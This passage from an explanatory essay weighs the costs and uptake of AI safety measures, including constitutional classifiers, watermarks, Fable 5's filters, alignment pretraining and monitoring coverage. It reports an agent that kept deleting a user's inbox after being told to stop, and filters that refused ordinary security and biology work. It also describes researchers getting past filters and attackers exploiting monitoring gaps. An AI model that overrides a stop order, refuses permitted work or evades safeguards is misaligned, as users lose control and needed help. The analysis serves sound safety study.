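This is plausible, but most interruptions seem to have little to do with safety. People most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical information or correct it, and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task, and 34 percent because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

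Experience may also make people less thorough when they check the finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22 percent fewer comments. These changes could mean either that the reviewers had stopped reading closely or that they had learned the agents' code was usually good.

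Interrupting an agent is also a poor substitute for prior approval when the damage is quick and permanent. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop.

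## Do users and developers abandon AI whose safety costs capability?

A permission prompt takes a developer a few seconds, but other safeguards can hinder users much more. A chatbot that refuses to discuss viruses is of little use to a virologist, who may turn to a competitor. An AI company may also decide against a safeguard that would make its product slower or less capable than everyone else's. Either way, a safeguard that does well in tests may protect few people.

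The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called these drawbacks the "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk, crediting the phrase to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thought people could deal with the tax by persuading developers to accept it or by doing research to reduce it. If a safe system were as capable and cheap as an unsafe one, nobody would have much reason to build the unsafe one.

In an early test, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models a long prompt containing examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, then checked whether the models got worse at other tasks (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). Small models got worse, but large ones hardly did. This was encouraging, though a prompt is one of the mildest safety measures.

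Dung and Mai (2025) say in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the main drawback of making a system safe is often lower performance. They point out that AI from 2010 couldn't cause a catastrophe, but a proposal to build nothing better would fail because its safety tax is far too high.

Safety measures can also require more computing power, delay a release, take effort to implement or make a system refuse harmless requests. These drawbacks affect different people. Users notice refusals, while the developer pays for the computing, at least until it raises its prices. A developer can often reduce one drawback by making another worse.

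### Two generations of a filter

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its constitutional classifiers, filters that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are named after the "constitution", the written rules Anthropic uses to generate their training examples.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation reduced the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent. But it also had costs that, in the view of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, limited its practical use. The second generation improved on all of them:

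| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests refused because of the filter | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | 19 | 5 |

The second generation uses less compute because it works in two stages, like the automatic checker in Claude Code. A simple probe reads the model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway, and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. The probe can have a low threshold for flagging because a flag leads only to another check. The stronger classifier reads the question and answer together, so it is harder to evade with code words.

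These figures are good evidence that a safeguard can become stronger and less burdensome at the same time, but the comparison is approximate because the attackers' questions and rewards changed between tests. The first refusal figure, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues measured the second in shadow mode, without blocking anything, so it doesn't show how people react to being refused.

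An average over all users can also hide a large loss of usefulness for a few, such as biologists. If a filter refuses 0.05 percent of all requests, and all those refusals fall on the 0.5 percent that concern biology, it refuses one biology request in ten.

### A model that wouldn't discuss biology

The safety measures on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, made it less capable mainly for people in a few fields. Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. Fable 5 had the same abilities but much stricter filters. When a filter flagged a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

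According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its filters to block some requests that are probably safe, because this "safety margin" makes it less likely that a dangerous one will get through. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, knowing that many of the flagged requests would be harmless. In the month before the launch, it also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

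How much users lose depends on what they want from the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by the company Vals AI, which scored Fable 5 once with the older model's answers included and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On a broad set of work tasks, the score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, which means about 40 percent of the correct answers came from the older model.

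Passing requests to an older model therefore greatly reduced the capability lost to the filters. Scientists who asked those questions in Anthropic's apps would usually have received a correct answer, though not from the model they had chosen. Performance may drop more on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed itself, compared with 17.6 percent of those on which Opus 4.8 took over. The tasks that triggered the filters may also have been harder to begin with.

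Anthropic could have avoided many of these refusals by releasing Fable 5 later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This seems reasonable, since programmers and writers got the model sooner and biologists could still use the older one. In August, a new filter cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent, although Fable 5 still wouldn't help with professional research in fields such as virology.

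Safeguards can also become more restrictive after a release. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 didn't return until July 1. A new filter now blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

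It isn't clear that the new filter improved safety much. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the incident, but if its finding is right, anyone the filter stops could get the same help from another model.

### What OpenAI's users said about watermarks

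The best-known evidence that users might leave concerns text watermarking, a safeguard that barely reduces a model's ability. A text watermark is a pattern in an AI model's choice of words that readers can't see. When several words would do equally well, the model normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key determines the choice, so anyone with the key can later estimate how likely it is that the model wrote the text.

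OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT by about 2023 but didn't release it. Willison (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on two surveys OpenAI ran in April 2023. In one, people worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. In the other, nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. The Decoder (2024) reports that the tool had been ready for around a year and that OpenAI was torn between transparency and what its users wanted.

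The two results are compatible because the people who would benefit from a watermark, such as teachers, are mostly not the ones who would have to accept it. Users also had a reason to object besides wanting to cheat, since 69 percent expected detection tools to lead to false accusations.

The survey doesn't show that 30 percent of users would have left, because "use less" could mean anything from one fewer conversation a month to closing an account, and people often don't do what they say they will in surveys. OpenAI could have measured the effect by adding the watermark for a random group of users and telling them about it. Google did part of this when it watermarked some Gemini answers and found no significant change in users' ratings. That test shows that the watermark didn't make the answers noticeably worse, but it doesn't show how users would react if they knew others could detect it.

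Willison argues that a watermark on one product would be ineffective and bad for business, because anyone determined to cheat could use another company's model. The survey question also assumed that a rival had no watermark. This has since changed in the EU, where the AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2, 2026, although the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that systems already on the market had until December 2.

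Several large developers have adopted text watermarks to comply with EU regulation, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that the company will watermark text from new models worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe. People who want unmarked text now have fewer developers to choose from, though they can still remove the watermark by rewriting the text thoroughly.

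### Complaints are not departures

Fable 5's filters drew many complaints from security researchers. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who said the model rejected anything indirectly related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the switch to the weaker model. If people have to avoid the word "secure" to get the best model's help, the filter could lead them to write less secure software.

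Suiche also partly defended the filters, saying it was better to block too much at first and relax the limits later than to start too loosely, according to 凤凰网's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026). Anthropic seems to have relaxed its limits since then. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, passes cybersecurity requests to an older model less often than Fable 5 does.

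Ordinary users complained too. Grush (2026) writes in *I used to love Claude* that Claude refused to help with a short story about aliens and religion, then agreed when he tried the same prompts in a new conversation. In a poll attached to his article, 36 percent of 168 voters said Claude had become too preachy, while 39 percent had had no problems. People who are annoyed with Claude are more likely to read such an article and vote, so the share among all users who find it too preachy is probably lower. Grush had considered switching to Google's Gemini, but mainly because it was better value.

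At least one developer turned to another model. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), techtipsy describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found and fixed one, but then a safeguard stopped the work. He could have applied for an exemption, but this meant showing identification, letting Anthropic keep his data and waiting several days. Instead, he used GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, which confirmed the problem and helped him fix it.

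One story can't show how common such departures are, but it shows why they are hard to count. The developer needed another model for one task and may have kept using Claude for everything else. In that case, Anthropic's user numbers would not have changed, even though the safeguard no longer covered the kind of request it was meant to check. Employees who use unapproved chatbots at work are hard to count for the same reason.

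The number of unprotected models available also does not show how many people have switched to them. Public websites offer thousands of downloadable models with their safeguards removed, but many are near-copies of each other, some may have hardly any users, and a person who downloads one may never have used a protected product. To measure switching, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after a safeguard changed.

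### The Pentagon and Claude

Sometimes an organisation abandons a system that its staff are still using. Anthropic's terms barred the US Defense Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and in February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, giving the department six months to phase them out. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

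Military staff reportedly still relied on Claude during the strikes on Iran that began the next day. This suggests they couldn't easily replace it, or had no time to, but it isn't evidence that they agreed with Anthropic's limits.

The dispute is weak evidence about the safety tax in the usual sense, because the limits didn't make Claude less capable at the work the military was already doing with it, and the political leaders who decided to leave objected to a supplier setting conditions. The dispute does show that one customer's decision can remove a very large number of users at once, whatever they think of the product.

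Some consumers moved toward Claude instead, and it became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend. Publicity probably explains part of the increase in downloads, but a company may also gain users by refusing to remove a safeguard.

### How many users can a safeguard afford to lose?

Suppose a strict safeguard prevents 90 percent of the harm its users would otherwise cause or suffer but drives away 40 percent of users, while a milder one prevents 60 percent and drives away 5 percent. If the people who leave get no protection elsewhere, the milder safeguard prevents slightly more of the total harm, 57 percent (0.95 × 60) compared with 54 percent (0.60 × 90).

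This changes if people leave for a product that has some protection of its own:

total harm prevented = share of harm from those who stay × protection here + share of harm from those who leave × protection there

If the rival product prevents half the harm, the strict safeguard's total rises to 74 percent (54 + 0.40 × 50) and the milder one's to 59.5 percent (57 + 0.05 × 50). The strict safeguard does better whenever the rival prevents more than about 9 percent of the harm, so the milder one is better only if people move to a product with almost no protection.

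It also depends on a very large loss of users. If users who left had no protection elsewhere, the strict safeguard would still prevent more harm than the milder one as long as it drove away fewer than about 37 percent of users. The loss would have been smaller than that even if everyone who told OpenAI they would use ChatGPT less had stopped using it.

So far, the calculation assumes that those who leave are no more dangerous than those who stay. This is often unrealistic, since someone who wants to build a weapon has more reason to avoid a weapons filter than someone who wants a recipe. The table keeps the overall losses at 40 and 5 percent but changes who leaves. In the second row, those who leave account for twice their proportional share of the harm, so the strict safeguard no longer covers 80 percent of it and the milder one no longer covers 10 percent. In the third row, they account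 for half their proportional share.

| Who leaves | Strict, no protection elsewhere | Milder, no protection elsewhere | Strict, rival prevents half | Milder, rival prevents half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical users | 54% | 57% | 74% | 59.5% |
| Mostly dangerous users | 18% | 54% | 58% | 59% |
| Mostly harmless users | 72% | 58.5% | 82% | 59.8% |

If dangerous users are the first to leave, the strict safeguard loses most of its value, and the milder one is better even when the rival product offers some protection. But the second row depends on the milder safeguard driving away few dangerous users. A weapons filter that works at all will frustrate people who want weapons, so both safeguards might drive away nearly all of them. The harm would then depend mostly on what the rival product allows.

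The third row may be closer to what happens with wrongful refusals. The security researchers who complained about Fable 5 were mostly trying to protect software. If such people leave, the safeguard keeps most of its effect against misuse, but defenders lose a good tool. The table leaves out this large loss, which would count against the strict safeguard even where that safeguard prevents the most harm.

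A less capable rival gives an attacker less help, even if it has no safeguards. When an attacker leaves a protected model for a weaker unprotected one, the formula counts the lost help as protection. This argument for strict safeguards is strong for the most capable models, where the alternatives are worst, and weak for abilities that many models share.

Dangerous users who stay and try to get around the filters also lose some of the model's capability. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions while using two techniques for disguising requests. Its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. Attackers may find techniques that reduce accuracy less, but a filter can reduce harm even when somebody gets past it.

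### Will developers choose the cheap techniques?

Users can only respond to safeguards that developers have decided to build. Developers should be more willing to adopt a technique that has few drawbacks for them, and the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback supports this. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This makes models both safer and better at following instructions, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it. Dung and Mai describe the method as standard.

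A more recent technique changes what a model reads during its early training. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on ordinary web text mixed with about 1 percent invented documents. In these documents, AI systems resisted temptations such as deceiving people or avoiding being switched off. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned choice.

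The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with the added documents. In scenarios the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. After both models went through the same later safety training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34 and 9 percent.

Tice and colleagues call the safety tax minimal because the models lost at most 4 percentage points on average across seven tests of ability. Developers also don't need a new kind of model or training method. They can get most of the benefit without starting again from scratch by adding the documents only in the last tenth of this early training.

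A loss of 4 points may not look minimal to a company competing for first place. Fable 5 scored only 3.5 percent higher than Opus 4.8 on one widely used index, and companies spend heavily for such a lead. The two scales are different, though, and a large model might lose less than a small one, as in Askell's experiment. A bigger doubt is whether a model that chooses the right answers on a multiple-choice test will also behave well when it can act. The paper makes a good case that developers could try the technique without giving up too much capability, but it can't show whether they will.

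### Cheap techniques may fail together

A common argument for safeguards that barely reduce capability is that a developer can use many of them at once, so that one catches what another misses. Suppose that each of ten techniques fails 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if they all fail under the same conditions, the chance of failure is still 10 percent, the same as with one technique.

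Dung and Mai use this calculation to argue that developers should care about how techniques fail as well as how often. Even a partial overlap in the causes of failure removes much of the benefit of adding techniques. If half of each technique's 10 percent failure rate comes from a cause that defeats all of them, a second technique reduces the chance of total failure from 10 to about 5.3 percent, and eight more reduce it only to about 5 percent.

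Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI safe and found that those that reduce capability least share almost all their weaknesses. These techniques include human feedback, feedback from another AI, and training a strong model with a weaker one as its supervisor. Each relies on a person or another model to judge whether an answer is good, which becomes difficult when the model being trained knows more than the judge. Each may also fail if a model learns to behave well only during training.

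Some techniques that require more resources have fewer of these weaknesses. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a difficult task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and the developer trains a stronger system on the combined result. This takes a lot of human effort, and Dung and Mai know of no leading model trained this way.

An important objection to choosing safeguards by how readily developers will adopt them is that the chosen safeguards may all fail under the same conditions. Each may be a sensible choice on its own, but a company that picks the ten techniques that reduce capability least could get little more protection than the first alone provides. A technique that reduces capability further but fails under different conditions could be a better addition, even if it fails more often.

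The comparison is less certain than the arithmetic. Dung and Mai call it exploratory, and they base it on their own judgements about what could go wrong, without experiments. Those judgements are sometimes inconsistent. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and to collusion between AI systems, but they mark it as free of both in their summary table.

Dung and Mai also suggest a middle way, combining AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive one. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by finding and altering the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty. In their analysis, the two together avoid nearly every weakness on the list at a moderate cost, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

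### Can a safer kind of AI compete?

Some researchers would accept a much larger safety tax and build AI tools instead of agents. An agent pursues goals by taking actions, while a tool only answers questions or makes recommendations and leaves the actions to people. A tool seems safer because it has no plans of its own that people could obstruct.

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools, which only give advice, will lose to agents, which act on their own, and gives two reasons. First, a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act, so a company that lets its AI act directly will be faster and cheaper. Second, agents should become more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to calculate, which data to study and which experiments to run will learn more than one that works with whatever it is given. If Branwen is right, people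 who start with a tool will keep giving it more freedom, because each increase makes it more useful.

The adoption of coding agents fits the economic argument. Programmers moved from tools that suggested lines of code to agents that write and run code, and experienced users approve more actions automatically. But programmers can test code and usually undo mistakes. People may be slower to give up control where an error is permanent.

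Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued for a non-agentic "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use these theories to answer questions, stating how uncertain each answer is. The system would have no goals in the world, so it should have no reason to deceive people or seek power.

Dung and Mai consider Scientist AI one of the most promising approaches in theory but see the safety tax as its main weakness. Scientist AI needs a new training method, and they expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. A company that built it would risk falling behind, so they suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less commercial pressure, should develop it.

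Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before it takes them. This partly answers Branwen, because the safe system would no longer have to compete with agents. But developers would want it, like Anthropic's filters, to be fast and cheap and to raise few false alarms. A large model that reasons about every action might not meet any of these demands easily.

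### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

Lowering the safety tax lets developers make their systems safer, but it can also lead them to build more dangerous ones. Robert Trager and colleagues published a model of this in 2022, in which competing developers divide their resources between safety and performance, and a more powerful system is harder to make safe. When research reduces the resources needed for safety, developers may put so much of the gain into performance that the risk of a disaster rises.

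In a simplified example, a company can release a modest system that earns $100 million and has a 1 percent chance of disaster, or an ambitious one that earns $120 million and has a 20 percent chance. It earns nothing if there is a disaster. The company expects to earn $99 million from the modest system and $96 million from the ambitious one, so it releases the modest one.

Now a new technique halves both risks at no cost. The modest system is then worth $99.5 million and the ambitious one $108 million, so the company switches to the ambitious one. The chance of disaster rises from 1 to 10 percent, even though each system has become safer.

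Pilots who fly lower because they trust their collision-avoidance system would be making the same kind of choice. Fable 5 may be another example. Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous to release widely without strong filters, so better filters allowed it to release a more dangerous model to the public. The release didn't necessarily increase the total risk, since the filters may have removed more danger than the model added.

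The effect isn't inevitable. If the new technique had reduced the ambitious system's risk to 0.5 percent instead of 10, the company would still have switched, but the chance of disaster would have fallen. The result also depends on who pays for a disaster. If the company had to pay $200 million to the people it harmed, the ambitious system with the original technique would be worth $88 million and the modest one $98.5 million. The company would then keep the modest system, and the chance of disaster would fall to 0.5 percent.

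## When is heavy use a bad sign?

Heavy use of a system that gives wrong advice can do more damage than no use at all. The Patriot crews who fired at friendly aircraft in 2003 were using their system much as the army had trained them to. Heavy use can also weaken skills that people need when the system is off, or hide a gap that an attacker can find. And records can show a high rate of use when people mostly aren't using the system. These are the best reasons not to judge a safety measure by how much people use it.

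### Following wrong predictions

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment that tested what nurses do when an AI program misjudges a patient. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely. Each person assessed ten cases, rating their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the program's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, both, or neither.

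Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for stable patients. Accurate predictions improved people's performance by 50 to 60 percent. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 percent, which presumably means that people worried more about the stable patients than about the ones in danger.

The program's notes hardly helped, even when they pointed to data that didn't support its prediction. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". A log of how closely people followed the program would have looked equally good whether the program was right or wrong.

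The program could still do more good than harm. If an accurate prediction improves performance by 55 percent and a badly wrong one reduces it by 100 percent, the program helps on average as long as fewer than about 35 percent of its predictions are badly wrong. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. A program that makes most of its mistakes on unusual patients would mislead nurses in the cases where their own judgement matters most. Nearly all the participants were students, and experienced nurses may be harder to mislead.

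### A checklist that everybody ticked

People may also record that they used a safety measure when they hardly did. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which a surgical team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the operation, and counts the sponges and needles.

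*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world. It compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and the complication rate from 11 to 7 percent.

Ontario made hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist, and from July 2010 reported use across the province never fell below 98 percent. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before the change with 106,000 after it, at 101 hospitals. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

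Recorded use would have been a poor guide to which programme worked better. In the first trial, Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps, and only 56.7 percent of patients received all six with the checklist, up from 34.2 percent. The two programmes' figures measure different things, but the hospitals with the lower figure improved more.

Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, thought Ontario's surgical teams had ticked the boxes on the checklist without carrying out the steps. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes his view that the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used". According to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, he cited as evidence a British study in which observers found 55 percent compliance with the checks before surgery and 9 percent with those after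 it.

Video recordings support Leape's suspicion. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched 45 operations in a Copenhagen operating room, where a nurse ticks off the items on a computer. Nurses marked 89 percent of the items as completed, but the videos showed that teams completed 47 percent. On average, only 76 percent of the people in the room stopped what they were doing to take part. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud, so they may have missed some silent checks. But silent checks don't get people to talk to each other, which the checklist is supposed to do.

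Ontario's patients also had less to gain. About 60 percent of them went home the same day, compared with about 10 percent in the first trial, and few people die after minor surgery. Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, argues in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the study covered too few deaths, too soon after the change, to settle whether the checklist reduces deaths. The data are compatible with effects from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. If the observed fall was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be worth having. But the study was large enough to make a halving of deaths, as in the first trial, very unlikely in Ontario.

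Urbach and his coauthors complained that few of their critics had considered the simpler explanation that the checklist doesn't work. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), they point out that many of the checklist's items were already standard practice. They also think earlier studies exaggerated the benefit by comparing patients who were not alike.

A Dutch study shows how this can happen. Patients whose teams completed the whole checklist were much less likely to die than patients treated before the hospital introduced it. But patients whose teams didn't complete it at all had 57 percent higher odds of death than the earlier patients. Skipping a new checklist can hardly make surgery more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed, so the teams had probably skipped it mostly for sicker patients, such as those who needed emergency surgery.

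The two sides still disagreed in 2019, when they debated the checklist in the medical journal BMJ (*Is WHO’s surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019). In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22 percent at hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, but not at other hospitals. Haynes and Gawande took this as evidence that the checklist works when teams adopt it properly. Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that hospitals able to finish such a programme differ from the rest in many other ways. The only published randomised trial they knew of covered two hospitals and found fewer complications but no statistically significant fall in deaths.

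Leape's explanation seems plausible given the videos, but it can excuse any failure unless someone measures use independently of the results. Ontario had only the hospitals' own reports, so its data can't show whether the checklist doesn't work or nobody used it properly. Either way, the reported 98 percent was nearly useless for judging the programme.

### Getting worse at the job

Even people who use a system properly may come to depend on it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how well 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without the software before and after the centres began using it routinely.

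*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 unassisted colonoscopies in the three months after. The fall is worrying, but the study wasn't randomised, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, especially if doctors chose which patients to examine with the software. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills by using AI.

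Beginners may respond differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with detection software did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. Or the software may teach beginners what to look for but lead experienced doctors to look less carefully.

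If the loss of skill is real, using the software some of the time could be worse than never using it. Suppose it raises the detection rate from 28 to 34 percent when it is on, but doctors who are used to it detect adenomas in only 22 percent of patients when it is off. A clinic with the software in one of its three examination rooms would have an average rate of 26 percent, below its original 28. It would need to use the software in more than half of its examinations to exceed its original rate.

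This example may also overstate the gain. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* notes that the software increased detection in randomised trials, but more recent studies of ordinary practice have cast doubt on whether it helps.

### Taking more risks

Protection may also make people less careful, which researchers call risk compensation or the Peltzman effect. Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) argued that American rules requiring seat belts and other safety features had not reduced road deaths overall. In his analysis, the rules saved some people inside cars, but drivers took more risks and more pedestrians died.

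Later studies disagree about how common this is. *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) compared Munich taxis with and without anti-lock brakes and found that both groups had about the same number of accidents. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that higher seat belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, and found no significant evidence that drivers became more dangerous to others.

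Risk compensation is probably strongest when people notice the protection and can gain something from it. Better brakes let a taxi driver go faster and brake later, while a seat belt doesn't change how the car handles. Similarly, a developer who trusts an automatic checker might let a coding agent work on a live database, where it can do more damage.

Extra risk-taking can do harm even when it doesn't cancel the whole benefit of a safety measure. If a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, the driver would have to crash twice as often to lose the whole benefit. But any increase in crashes puts pedestrians in more danger, and the belt doesn't protect them. A study of only the people using a safety measure would miss this harm.

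### Average use and the worst gap

Average use can be misleading when a measure is meant to stop someone from causing a catastrophe. Suppose a company's filter checks 99 percent of the requests to its AI model, and the other 1 percent go through an old version of the service that has no filter. The filter will check 99 percent of dangerous requests if they are spread evenly among all requests, but none of them if every attacker knows about the old version and uses it.

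| Attackers who know about the gap | Dangerous requests that meet the filter |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| One in 20 | 94% |
| Half | 49.5% |
| All | 0% |

The company's coverage is 99 percent of all requests in every row because attackers send too few requests to change the figure. Closing the old version would help a great deal, but raising coverage to 99.9 percent while leaving that version open would hardly help.

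Random failures are also dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the company closes the old version, but each dangerous request still has a 1 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others. A person who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, and a person who makes 300 has a 95 percent chance. If the company closes an account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 3 percent, provided the attacker can't open another account.

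High average coverage is much more valuable against accidents than against an adversary who looks for the weak point. Even with accidents, though, the gaps in coverage may not be random. The Dutch surgical teams seem to have skipped the checklist most often for the patients most likely to die. A company that monitors 99 percent of its AI systems should likewise want to know whether the remaining 1 percent includes its most capable one.

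This argument applies to test scores as well as use, since a benchmark score is also an average and can be high even when the filter always misses one kind of attack. To stop an attacker, a company has to look for the worst gap in both coverage and detection.

### Should anyone aim for more use?

Some researchers think use and reliance are the wrong goals. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, criticise studies that judge medical AI by trust, reliance, acceptance, and performance on the program's own task. Such studies often ask doctors to accept or reject a recommendation, but in practice a doctor may follow only part of it. A wrong diagnosis from the program may also prompt a doctor to order a useful test, a benefit that a count of wrong answers would miss. Doctors sometimes find other uses for a program, such as explaining a decision to colleagues.

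Sivaraman and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment. They still see a place for measures of reliance, but they want researchers to study reliance within realistic work and to look at what clinicians are trying to achieve.

Maw, Pandita and Burden (2026) similarly argue, in *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI*, that the benefit of AI will depend on how well hospitals introduce the tools and how well the tools fit the work, rather than on how many doctors use them. In a survey they discuss, two thirds of hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating hospital patients, were using AI in their work. They cite one randomised trial in which a language model did better than doctors at diagnosis, but giving doctors the model didn't improve their reasoning. In another trial, doctors who received training and followed a planned way of working with AI became much more accurate.

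These are good objections to counting users, but they don't show that use is irrelevant. The doctors in the second trial benefited because they used the AI well, and they could not have benefited without using it. The sensible response is to measure how well people use a tool separately from how much they use it.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show how much difference this makes when a person must accept or reject a program's recommendation on a yes-or-no question. There are two ways to reach a correct decision, so

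final accuracy = share of cases where the person follows correct advice + share where the person overrides wrong advice

Suppose a program is right in seven cases out of ten, and a person follows its advice in seven cases. If those are the seven correct ones, the person gets all ten cases right. If the person instead overrides three correct recommendations and follows all three wrong ones, only four decisions are right. Choosing at random which seven to follow would give an average of 5.8 right decisions, fewer than the seven from always following the program. The rate of reliance is 70% in each case except the last, where the person always follows the program.

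Surgical researchers have developed a comparable measure for the checklist. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) describes CheckPOINT, a tool observers use to rate a team from 1 to 7 on how fully it follows the checklist, how well it communicates, its attitude and its engagement. In a Belgian study of 212 procedures, teams with an electronic checklist completed fewer items than teams with a paper one, but the study found no significant difference in how well they communicated or how engaged they were, which a count of completed items would not have shown.

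How well a team uses a safety measure is harder to assess than how much they use it. Somebody has to watch the team or work out which recommendations were right, and a hospital may not learn the right answer for months. Better decisions also may not lead to measurably better health, as in the AI Consult trial. If a measure is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, people can use drills and planted mistakes to test whether staff respond well, but they have no real cases to test whether that response is enough.

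## Can people be made to use the stronger system?

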